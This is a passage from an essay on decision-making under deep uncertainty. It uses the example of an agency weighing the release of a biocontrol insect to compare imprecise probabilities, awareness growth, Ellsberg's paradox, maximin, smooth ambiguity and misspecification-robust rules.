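Suppose the agency builds its set only from variants of the main model and gets a range of 0.08% to 0.12%. Release is the better choice at every value in that range. The report looks cautious because it gives a range, but it omits the 2% estimate.

New evidence may not correct the omission, because standard updating only shifts belief among the models already on the list. *Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill, 2022) begins with a remark by the finance chief of Goldman Sachs in August 2007 that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves several days in a row". If price changes followed a bell curve, nobody should expect even one such move in the lifetime of the universe. An investor who has a single model and updates in the standard way still keeps that model, because there is no other model to shift belief to.

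Hill proposes that when evidence conflicts with people's beliefs, they should keep the beliefs they are most confident in and give up the others. In his example, an investor has one preferred model, a wider set of models that use the same parameter values, and a still wider set that varies those values too. A model is kept only if it assigned the observed shock a probability of at least 5% at the low confidence level, 1% at the medium level or 0.1% at the high level. The preferred model fails the first test, so the investor turns to the wider sets and becomes less certain after the shock, which seems right. This works only if the investor already had a wider set of models.

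### When the set is too wide

A range of 0 to 1 for the chance of harm is safe from refutation, but it puts the expected utility of release anywhere between 100 and −10,000. Worse, the range may never shrink. The usual way to update a set is to update each probability in it separately. Let x be the starting probability of a hypothesis, and suppose new evidence is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The updated probability is

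10x ÷ (10x + 1 − x)

The same evidence raises a starting value of 50% to 91%, 1% to 9%, and 0.1% to 1%. However strong the evidence is, if the starting value can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the result.

Vallinder applies this to a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Most people would conclude that the coin is close to fair, but someone who started with the full range of probabilities still has the full range for the next toss. Joyce accepts this, writing that "you cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", because learning requires some earlier view about what the data would show.

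Cutting off the extremes does not solve the problem. Suppose the set includes only opinions that start between 10% and 90% and rule out no possible bias. Vallinder proves that every value between those limits is still in the set after any number of tosses, because some of the opinions change extremely slowly. One might start at 80%, as if based on a million earlier tosses, and 500 heads in the next 1,000 would move it only to 79.97%.

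Limiting how stubborn the opinions in the set can be would work. If none may count for more than ten earlier tosses, the range after the 1,000 tosses is about 49.5% to 50.5%. But the evidence gives no reason to choose ten rather than some other limit. Vallinder argues that this creates a dilemma for Joyce, who rejected single numbers because they go beyond the evidence. He also argues that on a strict version of Joyce's view, almost every belief would start out as wide as possible and stay that way. This seems a decisive objection to the strict version. It is a weaker objection to Walley, who thought that the full range was a trivial model of little practical use and that one could learn reasonably well with slightly narrower sets.

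Ignorance about one question can also spread to another. In a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, someone takes a statement you know nothing about and writes whichever is true, the statement or its denial, on the heads side of a fair coin. They write the other on the tails side and paint over the heads and tails markings. The coin lands with the statement facing up. Before the toss, the probability of heads was 50%. Now the coin shows heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false, so if your probability range for the statement is 0 to 1, you must give heads the same range.

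Even with a short list of 0.1% and 2%, the agency has trouble learning from experience. If each model fixes the chance of harm, a thousand harmless releases would change neither figure, but the 2% model would fit the record increasingly badly. Hill's thresholds use this worsening fit to determine when the agency can drop that model. If other countries released the insect without harm, the agency could drop it after about 150 releases for a decision that needs low confidence, about 230 for medium and about 340 for high. Release could be catastrophic, so the agency should wait for 340.

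Hill makes a similar argument about an untested drug that cures 75 of its first 100 patients. An investor who updates the full range point by point learns nothing from the trial. If the investor instead keeps only the hypothesis that best fits the data, which is another established rule, they settle on exactly 75% after one small trial. Hill regards these as the most cautious and the boldest settings of a single method, and chooses between them according to the stakes. But Vallinder notes that with a threshold, the order in which evidence arrives can change the result, and every member of the set may be eliminated.

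### Possibilities nobody has listed

Helgeson points out that decision theory's tools, including sets of probabilities, start from a table that already lists the relevant states and options. Unawareness leaves gaps in that table. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count people as unaware of a possibility if they could not take it into account without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. This definition covers both scientific ignorance and forgetfulness.

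One of their examples is close to the insect case. A conservationist considers releasing a moth to control prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Her table has two states: the moth eats the cactus, or it doesn't. She has not thought of a state in which the moth eats native plants instead, and her list of options leaves out a targeted chemical. The story is loosely based on Australia in the 1920s, where the moth did wipe out the cactus. Other species introduced there turned out badly, so the moth's success is a poor reason to trust her table.

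The simplest remedy is to add a catch-all, a state described only as "something not on the list". If the agency starts with the main model's 0.1% and assumes that anything in the catch-all would be as bad as the harm it already fears, the pilot becomes the better choice once the catch-all has a probability of only about 0.32%. The agency can't learn from this calculation whether 0.32% is reasonable, and an unforeseen effect could also be harmless or even welcome. Karni and Vierø (2014) show how a person's choices could reveal both a probability of discovering unknown consequences and a utility for them. This gives the catch-all a mathematical basis, but a person's choices can be consistent and still rest on a bad guess. It is also hard to use evidence to revise the catch-all's probability, because "something else" makes no particular result of the pilot likely or unlikely.

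When someone discovers a new possibility, the agency has to give it a probability and lower the others. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the agency learns that the insect might carry a plant virus, and gives a third model that includes the virus a 20% chance of being correct. The first two models drop from 90% and 10% to 72% and 8%, still nine to one. If the virus model puts the chance of harm at 5%, the average chance of harm rises from 0.29% to about 1.2%, and the pilot becomes the better choice. The rule provides no way to choose the 20%.

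The ratio may also need to change. If the main model's team missed the virus through carelessness, the discovery is a reason to trust their other work less. Steele and Stefánsson offer counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism and accept that new awareness can upset old beliefs in radical and unpredictable ways. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have since relaxed the theory so that a discovery can also rule out states that once seemed possible. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends orthodox Bayesianism and its catch-alls, and holds that growing awareness means getting better at drawing distinctions. On that view, the agency had already counted the virus under "something else" and has now learned to tell it apart from the rest.

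Steele and Stefánsson think people can often predict that they will discover a new possibility, though not which one, and can prepare for it. For example, even supporters of proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight admit that the global consequences are beyond present science. An agency that has repeatedly been surprised after introducing new species should likewise expect another surprise, and can treat that as a reason for caution. It is much harder to predict from past surprises how bad the next one will be.

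Recent work tries to build this kind of self-doubt into formal models. *Unintended Consequences (2026)* starts with a person who experiments to find out what causes what. She remains certain that the correct model is on her current list, however often events have forced her to abandon earlier beliefs. The paper then describes a person who knows that her list is incomplete but cannot name what is missing. If she could name it, she could give it a probability.

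*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns (2025)* considers a computer program that learns by trial and error and runs into situations it had no record of. The method gives each new situation a neutral starting value, from which the program learns. The paper proves that the program's losses while learning stay comparable to those of existing methods that never face such situations. That guarantee depends on many attempts, which a decision maker facing a single irreversible release does not have.

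Other people may know what the decision maker has missed, but they may have reasons to reveal only part of it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness (2025)* raises such selective disclosure as a difficulty for reverse Bayesianism. If a company that wants to sell the insect tells the agency about a new possibility, the agency should ask why the company mentioned it before adding it and leaving the old ratios unchanged. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness (2025)* suggests paying for disclosure. In its auction for complex projects, bidders can point out contingencies over several rounds, and then the lowest bid wins. If only one bidder is first to raise everyone's awareness to the group's full combined level, that bidder may receive a payment, even if someone else gets the contract. The insect agency could offer similar rewards to rival laboratories, though it would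 learn only of dangers that somebody had already thought of.

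## Choosing a rule for comparing the options

The agency in the release example has two models and a rough idea of how far it trusts each one, but it still needs a rule for choosing among its options. Decision theorists have proposed many such rules, and much of the appeal of several comes from a thought experiment about drawing balls from an urn.

### Ellsberg's urn

The urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are black, and the other 60 are red or yellow in a proportion that nobody reveals. A player draws one ball at random and may win $100, depending on the bet:

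| Bet | Black (30 balls) | Red (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Red | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Black or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Red or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked people to choose between bets on black and red, and then between bets on "black or yellow" and "red or yellow". (His 30 balls were red rather than black, which doesn't affect the argument.) Most people preferred black in the first choice and "red or yellow" in the second. Both choices look sensible because each favours the bet with a known chance of winning, one in three for black and two in three for "red or yellow".

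Together, though, they break one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage had derived expected utility in 1954. According to his sure-thing principle, if two options have the same outcome in some state, that outcome should not affect the choice between them. The conflict arises as follows:

1. The bets on black and on red both pay nothing if the ball is yellow, so the yellow column should play no part in choosing between them.
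2. Raise the yellow payoff from $0 to $100 in both bets. They become "black or yellow" and "red or yellow".
3. The yellow payoffs are still equal, so anyone who preferred black to red should now prefer "black or yellow".
4. Most people choose "red or yellow".

The rationale for the principle is that if someone would choose black on learning that the ball was not yellow, and would not care which bet they held on learning that it was yellow, they seem to have no reason to wait for the news. Also, no probabilities are consistent with the common choices. Preferring black to red requires P(black) > P(red), but preferring "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" requires P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow), which means P(red) > P(black).

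Ellsberg informally tried such choices on some of the leading theorists of his day. Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. Howard Raiffa broke them by instinct and felt guilty about it, and others broke them cheerfully. Savage wanted to violate his own principle when Ellsberg last tested him.

### Averaging the models

On the release example, the main rules recommend all three options between them:

| Rule | What the numbers are | Release | Pilot | Decline | Choice |
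|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with averaged models | average over the models, weighted 0.9 and 0.1 | 70.7 | 58.4 | 0 | release |
| Maximin | worst outcome | −10,000 | −500 | 0 | decline |
| Maxmin expected utility | lowest expected utility on either model | −102 | 48.8 | 0 | pilot |
| Weighted best and worst | 25% lowest and 75% highest expected utility | 41.9 | 56.8 | 0 | pilot |
| Smooth rule | average with a penalty for disagreement between the models | 44.1 | 58.3 | 0 | pilot |
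| Minimax regret | largest shortfall from the best option (lower is better) | 150.8 | 30.5 | 89.9 | pilot |

The orthodox approach is to give each model a probability and average:

value of an option = sum over models of (probability of the model × the option's expected utility on that model)

The case for averaging rests on Savage's theorem that anyone whose choices satisfy his axioms acts as if they had a definite probability for every state and maximised expected utility. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, point out that on this view it does not matter where the probabilities come from.

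Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, object that the axioms may persuade people that they ought to have a probability without helping them find a reasonable one. Two agencies could therefore satisfy every axiom and still make opposite choices about the insect. Heal and Millner note that Savage himself recommended the theory only for "small worlds", where you can look before you leap.

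### Worst and best outcomes

At the opposite extreme is maximin, which requires no probabilities at all:

value of an option = its worst outcome in any state

The statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin in the 1940s. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, quote his view that it is generally "a reasonable solution of the decision problem" when prior probabilities do not exist or the experimenter does not know them. It is attractive for policy because people need only agree on how to rank the outcomes. Heal and Millner describe a 1997 study in which Woodward and Bishop applied maximin to a climate model with one ordinary scenario and one catastrophic one. The best policy was to act as though the catastrophic scenario were correct, and change course in 2085 if it turned out not to be.

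For the insect agency, the worst outcomes are −10,000, −500 and 0, so under maximin it should decline. It should still decline if the chance of harm were one in a billion, or if a successful release were worth a million instead of 100. The same is true if the harm were −1 instead of −10,000, as long as the pilot could still cause a loss. Maximin uses only evidence about which outcomes are possible, so the agency would not use its two models' estimates, which both put the chance of harm at 2% or less.

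Leonid Hurwicz, an economist, proposed a less gloomy version in 1951. The decision maker picks a weight *a* between 0 and 1 for the worst case and gives the rest to the best:

value of an option = (*a* × worst outcome) + ((1 − *a*) × best outcome)

With equal weights, release scores −4,950, the pilot −220 and declining 0, so declining is best. The pilot becomes the best choice if the agency sets *a* below about 10.7%, and release does if it sets *a* below about 0.42%. These are exactly the probabilities of harm at which the option with the highest expected utility changes. The thresholds match because the example has only two states, so the weight on the worst outcome enters the calculation just as a probability of harm would. An agency that uses Hurwicz's rule here to avoid choosing a probability therefore in effect chooses one when it sets *a*.

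With three or more states, the rule has a different problem because it ignores every outcome between an option's best and worst. Hurwicz argued that this is unavoidable for anyone completely ignorant of the probabilities, and he later refined the argument with Kenneth Arrow. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives a simplified proof in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). Suppose one option pays 0 in states 1 and 2 and 100 in state 3, while another pays 100 in states 1 and 2 and 0 in state 3. Each option pays the same in state 1 as in state 2, so merging them into a single state should make no difference. Each option then pays 100 in one of two states, and a person with no idea which state is likelier should be indifferent between the options. It follows that an option that pays 100 in two of the three original states is no better than one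 that pays 100 in only one.

Each step seems harmless, but the conclusion is hard to accept. Pettigrew adds that the assumptions nearly contradict each other. They do contradict each other if one also requires that an option be preferred whenever it is better in one state and equal in the rest. He now thinks that focusing on the two extremes is too restrictive. The argument also depends on complete ignorance, which is rare. Even the player in the urn example knows that a third of the balls are black.

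Rules of this kind also cannot explain how people bet on the urn. All four bets have a worst outcome of $0 and a best outcome of $100, so maximin and Hurwicz's rule both rank them equally.

### The worst model instead of the worst outcome

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule that does fit the common choices. They suggest that the player has too little information to settle on one probability, considers a set of them, and judges each bet by the least favourable:

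value of an option = its lowest expected utility on any probability in the set

The bet on black has an expected payoff of $33.33 whatever the urn contains, while the bet on red could be worth nothing, because there may be no red balls. The bet on "red or yellow" always has an expected payoff of $66.67, while "black or yellow" could be worth as little as $33.33, because there may be no yellow balls. A player who follows this rule therefore makes both of the common choices.

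The theorem behind maxmin expected utility depends on weakening an axiom called independence. Suppose someone prefers option F to option G. Under independence, they should also prefer a coin flip between F and some third option H to a coin flip between G and H. The urn shows why a cautious person might refuse. A bet on red and a bet on yellow look equally good, and each has a chance of winning somewhere between 0 and two in three. If the player flips a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, the chance of winning is

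(½ × red balls ÷ 90) + (½ × yellow balls ÷ 90) = 60 ÷ 180 = ⅓

however many balls are red. The coin removes the ambiguity, so the mixture is worth more to this player than either bet alone. Independence does not allow for that kind of hedging. Gilboa and Schmeidler require it only when H is a constant, something with the same prospects in every state, since mixing with a constant cannot hedge anything. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which mixing two equally good options never makes things worse. With a few standard axioms, these two yield the rule.

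For the insect, the lowest expected utilities are −102 for release, 48.8 for the pilot and 0 for declining. Under maxmin expected utility, the choice here depends only on the highest estimate of the chance of harm in the set. The agency should release the insect if that estimate is below 0.42%, run the pilot if it is between 0.42% and 10.7%, and decline if it is above 10.7%. Adding one poorly supported model that puts the chance of harm at 12% would therefore be enough to make declining the recommended choice. The rule does not rank the models by plausibility, so all the judgement goes into deciding which ones to include.

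Gilboa and Marinacci concede that the rule can seem "almost paranoid", as if nature would pick the most harmful probability. They reply that the set in the theorem need not contain every probability consistent with the evidence. It describes how the person chooses, and a bolder person with the same evidence would act on a smaller set. This makes the rule less extreme, but a minister who reads that the agency considered the range from 0.1% to 2% can't tell from the range alone how much of it reflects ignorance and how much reflects caution.

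Hurwicz's rule for outcomes can also be applied to models. The agency puts weight *a* on an option's lowest expected utility and the remaining weight on its highest, a rule economists call alpha-maxmin. Release is then worth 89.9 − 191.9*a* and the pilot 59.44 − 10.64*a*, so the agency should switch to the pilot when *a* passes about 0.17. This matches the 17% at which an orthodox agency would switch, because the rival model is worse for both options and *a* again acts as that model's probability. The match fails when the options have different worst cases. For example, a bet on red does worst in an urn with no red balls and a bet on yellow does worst in an urn with no yellow balls, and no single probability gives extra weight to both urns.

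Although the rule is simple, it is surprisingly hard to justify. According to Gilboa and Marinacci, one attempt to derive it from axioms allows only the weights 0 and 1 when the number of states is finite.

Ellsberg's own suggestion used a best estimate as well as a worst case. The decision maker forms the estimate, decides how much confidence *p* it deserves, and scores each option as

(*p* × expected utility on the best estimate) + ((1 − *p*) × lowest expected utility in the set)

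If the agency's best estimate is the average weighted 0.9 and 0.1, it should release the insect only if *p* is above about 92%. Few people would claim that much confidence in a weighting they could not test. As evidence comes in, *p* can rise and the choices move towards those that maximize expected utility, which seems sensible, but the theory includes no method for measuring *p*.

### A penalty for disagreement between models

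A committee that finds maxmin expected utility too pessimistic may want to use the models' relative plausibility and still treat their disagreement as a cost. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, provide a rule for this:

value of an option = sum over models of (probability of the model × φ(expected utility on that model))

The function φ rises with expected utility, but more and more slowly, so low values lower the total more than equally distant high values raise it. Economists model aversion to ordinary risk the same way, with a second $1,000 adding less utility than the first. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to averaging.

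A convenient choice is φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx), where α measures aversion to ambiguity. With α = 0.01 and the agency's weights of 0.9 and 0.1, e^(−αx) for release is 0.407 on the main model and 2.773 on the rival, and the weighted average is 0.6436. Release is therefore as good as a sure value of −ln(0.6436) ÷ 0.01, or 44.1. The models nearly agree about the pilot, so ambiguity aversion barely lowers its value, which is 58.3.

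With α = 0.001 the result reverses, at 69.0 for release and 58.4 for the pilot. The switch comes at an α of about 0.0056. If two equally likely models valued an option at 100 and 0, an agency with that α would treat the option as worth 43 instead of 50. This mild aversion is enough to move the agency from release to the pilot. As α grows without limit, the rule becomes maxmin expected utility.

The main advantage of the smooth rule is that it separates information from attitude. Klibanoff and colleagues object that when an economist enlarges the set of probability distributions in maxmin expected utility, nobody can tell whether the person in the model has become less informed or more cautious. Under the smooth rule, two agencies with the same evidence can use the same weights and differ only in α, which represents their attitude.

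The rule requires weights on the models, so someone who kept a set of probabilities because the evidence did not support 0.9 and 0.1 now has to supply those numbers, as well as α. The rule also violates the sure-thing principle. Klibanoff and colleagues define the weights through a person's preferences among bets on which model is right, but nobody could settle such a bet about the insect without a long run of releases. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the rule a foundation that does not need those bets. They study the special case of a decision maker who believes that data could reveal the true probabilities, but the agency cannot count on data to do that before it acts.

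### Regret

Savage also discussed a rule for people who cannot assign probabilities. The economist Charles Manski has since argued for it in public policy, for instance in choosing medical treatments. The regret of an option on a given model is the amount by which it falls short of the best option available on that model:

regret = expected utility of the best option on the model − expected utility of this option on the model

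An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option on a given model. Under minimax regret, the agency chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Release is best on the main model, where the pilot's regret is 89.9 − 59.44, or about 30.5, and declining has a regret of 89.9. The pilot is best on the rival model, where release has a regret of 48.8 + 102 = 150.8. The agency should run the pilot, because its regret is at most about 30.5 on either model.

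Unlike maximin, minimax regret counts missed benefits as well as losses. Heal and Millner describe its aim as coming as close as possible to the best result in every state. To use it, people must agree on how much better one outcome is than another, while maximin requires them to agree only on the ranking.

The regret rule also satisfies the sure-thing principle. If two bets pay the same on yellow, their regrets on yellow are equal whatever the payoff is, so the rule does not explain Ellsberg's urn. But it violates the independence of irrelevant options, the condition that adding an option nobody chooses should not change the choice among the others. Suppose a company proposes to release the insect in three regions at once, tripling both the possible gain and the possible loss. The proposal is worth 300 if the insect is harmless and −30,000 if it is harmful, so its expected utility is 269.7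 on the main model and −306 on the rival.

| Option | Largest regret without the triple release | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 150.8 | 179.8 |
| Pilot | 30.5 | 210.3 |
| Decline | 89.9 | 269.7 |
| Triple release | – | 354.8 |

The triple release has the largest regret, so the agency rejects it. But including it raises the best outcome available under the main model, which increases the pilot's regret so much that the agency chooses the single release instead. A defender of the rule can reply that regret is always relative to the available options, and that the new proposal shows how much benefit caution might forgo. This reply doesn't help much when the agency has just rejected the only option that would capture the extra benefit. Applicants could also exploit the rule by filing an extravagant proposal alongside the one they want.

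The agency can also apply minimax regret to raw outcomes. Declining then has a largest regret of 100, compared with 500 for the pilot and 10,000 for release, so the agency should decline. Under maximin, too, declining is best on raw outcomes and the pilot is best when the agency compares expected utilities on the two models. For this insect, whether the agency uses the models' probabilities matters more than whether it looks at worst cases or regrets.

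### Rules that only exclude options

All of these rules produce a recommendation, but some theorists think the evidence is often too weak to support one. The economist Truman Bewley proposed that one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected utility on every probability in the set. By this rule, the pilot is better than declining because it has a higher value on both insect models. Release beats the pilot on one model and loses on the other, so neither is better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, a small bonus would make release better, but adding 5 to its value on each model still leaves it ahead on one and behind on the other.

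Two tests use this idea to produce a shortlist. Under E-admissibility, which Levi proposed, an option stays on the list if it is best under at least one probability in the set. Under maximality, which Walley favoured, an option is removed only if some single alternative is better under every probability in the set. Both tests rule out declining and keep release and the pilot.

E-admissibility and maximality can disagree. Suppose the agency could also release the insect on a small island, an option worth 64 if the insect is harmless and −2,000 if it is harmful. Its expected utility is 61.9 on the main model and 22.7 on the rival. E-admissibility excludes the island release because it is never the best option. Full release is best on the main model, the pilot is best on the rival, and one or the other is best on every estimate in between. Maximality keeps the island release because no single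 option is better than it on every estimate. It beats the pilot on the main model and full release on the rival.

In either case the agency still has at least two options and no guidance on choosing between them. Bewley suggested inertia, which means keeping the status quo unless another option is better on every probability. Under this rule, if the agency has so far done nothing, it should move to the pilot and stop there. But if a previous government had already licensed the release, the agency should let it go ahead, even though the evidence is the same. Gilboa and Marinacci think inertia may describe organisations quite well, though they note that many people consider it less than rational.

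*Objective and Subjective Rationality* offers another way to choose when the models disagree. It calls a choice "objectively rational" if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility is at least as high. The agency would follow the models where they agree and use maxmin expected utility where they do not. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues similarly distinguish an incomplete ranking in the decision maker's mind from a complete one that governs behaviour, because a choice has to be made. For the insect, the first step rules out declining and the second selects the pilot. An official who reports both steps at least makes it clear that the evidence only ruled out declining, and that the pilot was chosen out of caution.

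### Whether aversion to ambiguity is rational

Aversion to ambiguity can change the agency's choice from release to the pilot, so it matters whether that aversion is a reasonable response to limited evidence or a mistake like misjudging odds.

Ellsberg imagined a follower of Savage objecting that the average already gives bad possibilities the weight they deserve, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. "Stop asking irrelevant questions and whining about how little you really know," the imaginary critic concludes. The person being criticized answers that he would back his best guess if the stakes were pennies, but when they are high he also wants to know how much he might reasonably expect to lose.

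The critic can also argue from the urns themselves. Ellsberg also described a choice between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the urn with the known mix. But a player can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to back in the unknown urn, which makes the chance of winning exactly 50%. Avoiding the unknown urn seems pointless if a coin toss can remove its only disadvantage.

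Gilboa and Marinacci find the argument tempting but think it misleads people about real decisions, which rarely have that symmetry. Nobody can get a 50% chance of severe warming by tossing a coin. A coin wouldn't help the insect agency either, because flipping one to choose between release and the pilot has an expected utility of −26.6 on the rival model, far worse than running the pilot. Gilboa and Marinacci argue that in most real problems people know too much to treat the possibilities as equally likely but too little to settle on one probability. Even plentiful data may not resolve this. When they entered the details of an imaginary 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators of heart disease risk, the answers ranged from 25% to 53%. Someone who bases an important decision on an arbitrary choice among those figures is not obviously more rational than someone who admits to not knowing.

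Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, attribute the common choices to a habit of suspicion that people carry from ordinary life into the laboratory. Suspicion is sensible when a person who offers a bet with hidden odds may have rigged them, and misplaced when nobody can manipulate the urn. This explanation is plausible for urns but only partly fits the insect case. Nobody rigs the natural odds against the agency, but a company that wants a licence may well choose to submit a model that favours it.

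Al-Najjar and Weinstein also test the choices by Gilboa and Schmeidler's standard, under which a decision is rational if the person does not regret it after seeing it analysed. Ellsberg's colleagues seem to meet it, since many kept their answers after he showed them the conflict with the axioms. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that those people had seen only half the analysis. In a sequence of choices, the same preferences can lead a person to honour sunk costs or refuse free information, and they expect most people to find that embarrassing. This is probably the most serious objection, though it applies less directly to a choice the agency makes only once.

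Even people's aversion to ambiguity may be less firmly established than its fame suggests. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, looked for the point at which people became indifferent between bets with known and unknown odds, and found aversion to ambiguity "only as a secondary phenomenon". Their experiment doesn't settle whether people should be averse to ambiguity.

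Ellsberg himself noted that a rule that penalises ambiguity will tend to favour current practice, "even perhaps at high risk", because people usually have confident estimates for familiar activities but not for new ones. That confidence may also be misplaced. If farmers now control the pest with a chemical whose long-term effects nobody has studied, the zeros in the agency's row for declining are also guesses.

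Heal and Millner doubt that either side has a decisive argument. They compare the dispute to one about values, in which policy analysis should give some weight to both positions. In the release example, the agency can at least state how much expected utility it gives up by choosing the pilot over release, which is 12.3 under its own best weighting of the models. If the rival model is correct, the pilot is better by 150.8.

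## Allowing for every stated model being wrong

Under maxmin expected utility, the agency in the release example runs the pilot, because the pilot is worth at least 48.8 under either model. That minimum holds only if one of the two models is correct. If the true chance of harm were 15%, the pilot would be worth −24 and the agency should have declined. The rule values the pilot using the more pessimistic model's estimate of 2% and ignores any higher chance of harm, even 2.1%. If a third model with an estimate of 5% were added, the rule would still ignore anything above 5%.

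According to Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the assumption that the list contains the correct model goes back to Abraham Wald. They think the correct model is often like the phoenix in a libretto they quote: "that it exists, everyone says; where it is, nobody knows."

### A penalty for distance

Their remedy starts by distinguishing structured from unstructured models. A structured model has a scientific or practical argument behind it, as both insect models do. An unstructured model is any other way of assigning probabilities to the same outcomes. Nobody has a theory that puts the chance of harm at 3.7%, but the agency can still ask how its options would do if that were the figure. The criterion is

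value of an option = lowest value, over all probabilities p, of (expected utility under p + penalty for the distance from p to the nearest structured model)

The structured models carry no penalty. Because the penalty is added, a distant p determines the option's value only if the option does very badly under p.

The usual measure of distance is relative entropy. Suppose p is correct and someone else believes q. What happens will on average be more probable according to p than according to q, and relative entropy is the average logarithm of that ratio:

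R(p‖q) = sum over outcomes of p(outcome) × ln(p(outcome) ÷ q(outcome))

It is zero if p and q are the same. From the rival model's 2% chance of harm, the distance to 5% is 0.016 and the distance to 10% is 0.084. The penalty is λ × R(p‖q), where λ is a positive number that the decision maker chooses. A high λ means trust in the structured models and a low λ means fear that they are wrong. With λ at 1,000, the pilot fares as follows near the rival model:

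| Imagined chance of harm | Pilot's expected utility | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.8 | 0 | 48.8 |
| 3.45% | 40.7 | 4.4 | 45.1 |
| 5% | 32.0 | 16.3 | 48.3 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 84.3 | 88.3 |

The lowest total is 45.1, so that is the pilot's value on the rival model.

Hansen and Sargent brought this method into economics in 2001 from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to work even when the model of the machine is somewhat wrong. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, repeats their description of a game against a malevolent opponent who may distort the model within limits. The opponent is only a device for finding where a plan is fragile. Economists call the version that penalizes distortion "multiplier preferences". In the related "constraint preferences", distortion carries no penalty, but the distorted model must stay within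 a fixed distance of the original.

As λ grows without limit, every departure from the structured models is penalized too heavily to matter, and the criterion becomes maxmin expected utility. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) notes that with only one structured model, this limit is ordinary expected utility. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues conclude that maxmin expected utility suits people who know that the correct model is on their list, or who don't mind that it may be missing.

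### The release example

With relative entropy, the agency does not have to search through the unstructured models, because the minimum has an exact formula:

value on one structured model = −λ × ln(average of exp(−utility ÷ λ))

The average uses that model's own probabilities, and the option's final value is its lowest value across the structured models. For the pilot on the rival model at λ = 1,000, the average is (0.98 × e^(−0.06)) + (0.02 × e^0.5) = 0.9559, so the pilot's value on that model is −1,000 × ln(0.9559), or about 45.1, as before. Declining is always worth 0.

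| λ | Release, main model | Release, rival model | Pilot, main model | Pilot, rival model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 89.9 | −102 | 59.4 | 48.8 | pilot |
| 5,000 | 67.4 | −514 | 59.4 | 48.2 | pilot |
| 1,000 | −3,132 | −6,090 | 59.2 | 45.1 | pilot |
| 150 | −8,964 | −9,413 | 54.0 | −29.5 | decline |

The pilot's value falls to zero at a λ of about 187, where the imagined chance of harm is 29%. At any lower λ, the agency should decline the pilot.

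The value of release collapses much sooner. At λ = 1,000, the calculation of its value under the main model uses a 96% chance of harm instead of the model's own 0.1%. This is because the loss is ten times λ, which multiplies the odds of harm by e^10, or about 22,000. At this λ, release beats the pilot only if a model's chance of harm is below about one in 600,000, compared with 0.42% under ordinary expected utility.

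It is hard to believe that anyone who takes the main model seriously should reason as if harm were nearly certain. Much of this comes from relative entropy and not from the general theory, since the axioms of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues allow other distances. One of their alternatives, based on the Gini index, gives

value on one structured model = expected utility − (variance of utility ÷ 2λ)

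The shortcut works for the values here, though it fails for some options. At λ = 1,000, release is now worth 39 on the main model, with an imagined chance of harm of 1.1%. The agency still runs the pilot, because release is worth about −1,100 on the rival model. But it would keep preferring the pilot to declining until λ fell to about 63. A value of λ therefore means little without a chosen distance.

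### When the models disagree

Like the rules that only exclude options, the criterion starts from an incomplete ranking. One option ranks above another if its value is higher on every structured model after allowing for misspecification. At λ = 1,000 this ranking settles the choice, because the pilot beats both alternatives on both models. At λ = 5,000 it doesn't, because release is better than the pilot on the main model but far worse on the rival.

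Two axioms connect this ranking to the final choice. Consistency requires the agency to follow the incomplete ranking wherever it ranks two options. Caution requires the agency to choose a certain payoff over an uncertain option unless the incomplete ranking favours the uncertain one. At λ = 150, for instance, the pilot is better than declining on the main model but worse on the rival, so the agency should decline and take the certain payoff of zero. Together with the paper's other axioms, these two imply that an option's value is its lowest value across the structured models.

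The agency with λ = 150 declines the pilot even though the pilot's expected utility is at least 48.8 under both stated models. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, within their framework, anyone who always follows the stated models when they agree about expected utility must be using maxmin expected utility, which makes no allowance for misspecification. An official who fears misspecification must therefore be ready to overrule all the experts at once, which may be hard to defend in public.

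Caution is the axiom most open to doubt, and the theory works without it. The agency can average the values across models instead of taking the lowest. With weights of 0.9 on the main model and 0.1 on the rival, it should release the insect if λ is above about 15,000, run the pilot at lower values, and decline at the lowest. If no model on the list is correct, the 0.1 cannot be the probability that the rival is correct, so Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the rival is the closest approximation on the list.

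The weights could be wrong too, so Hansen and Sargent allow separate penalties for doubts about the weights and doubts about the models. They add that axioms other economists wrote with robust control in mind actually describe doubts about the weights, at least when the unknown state is which model applies.

### Choosing λ without data

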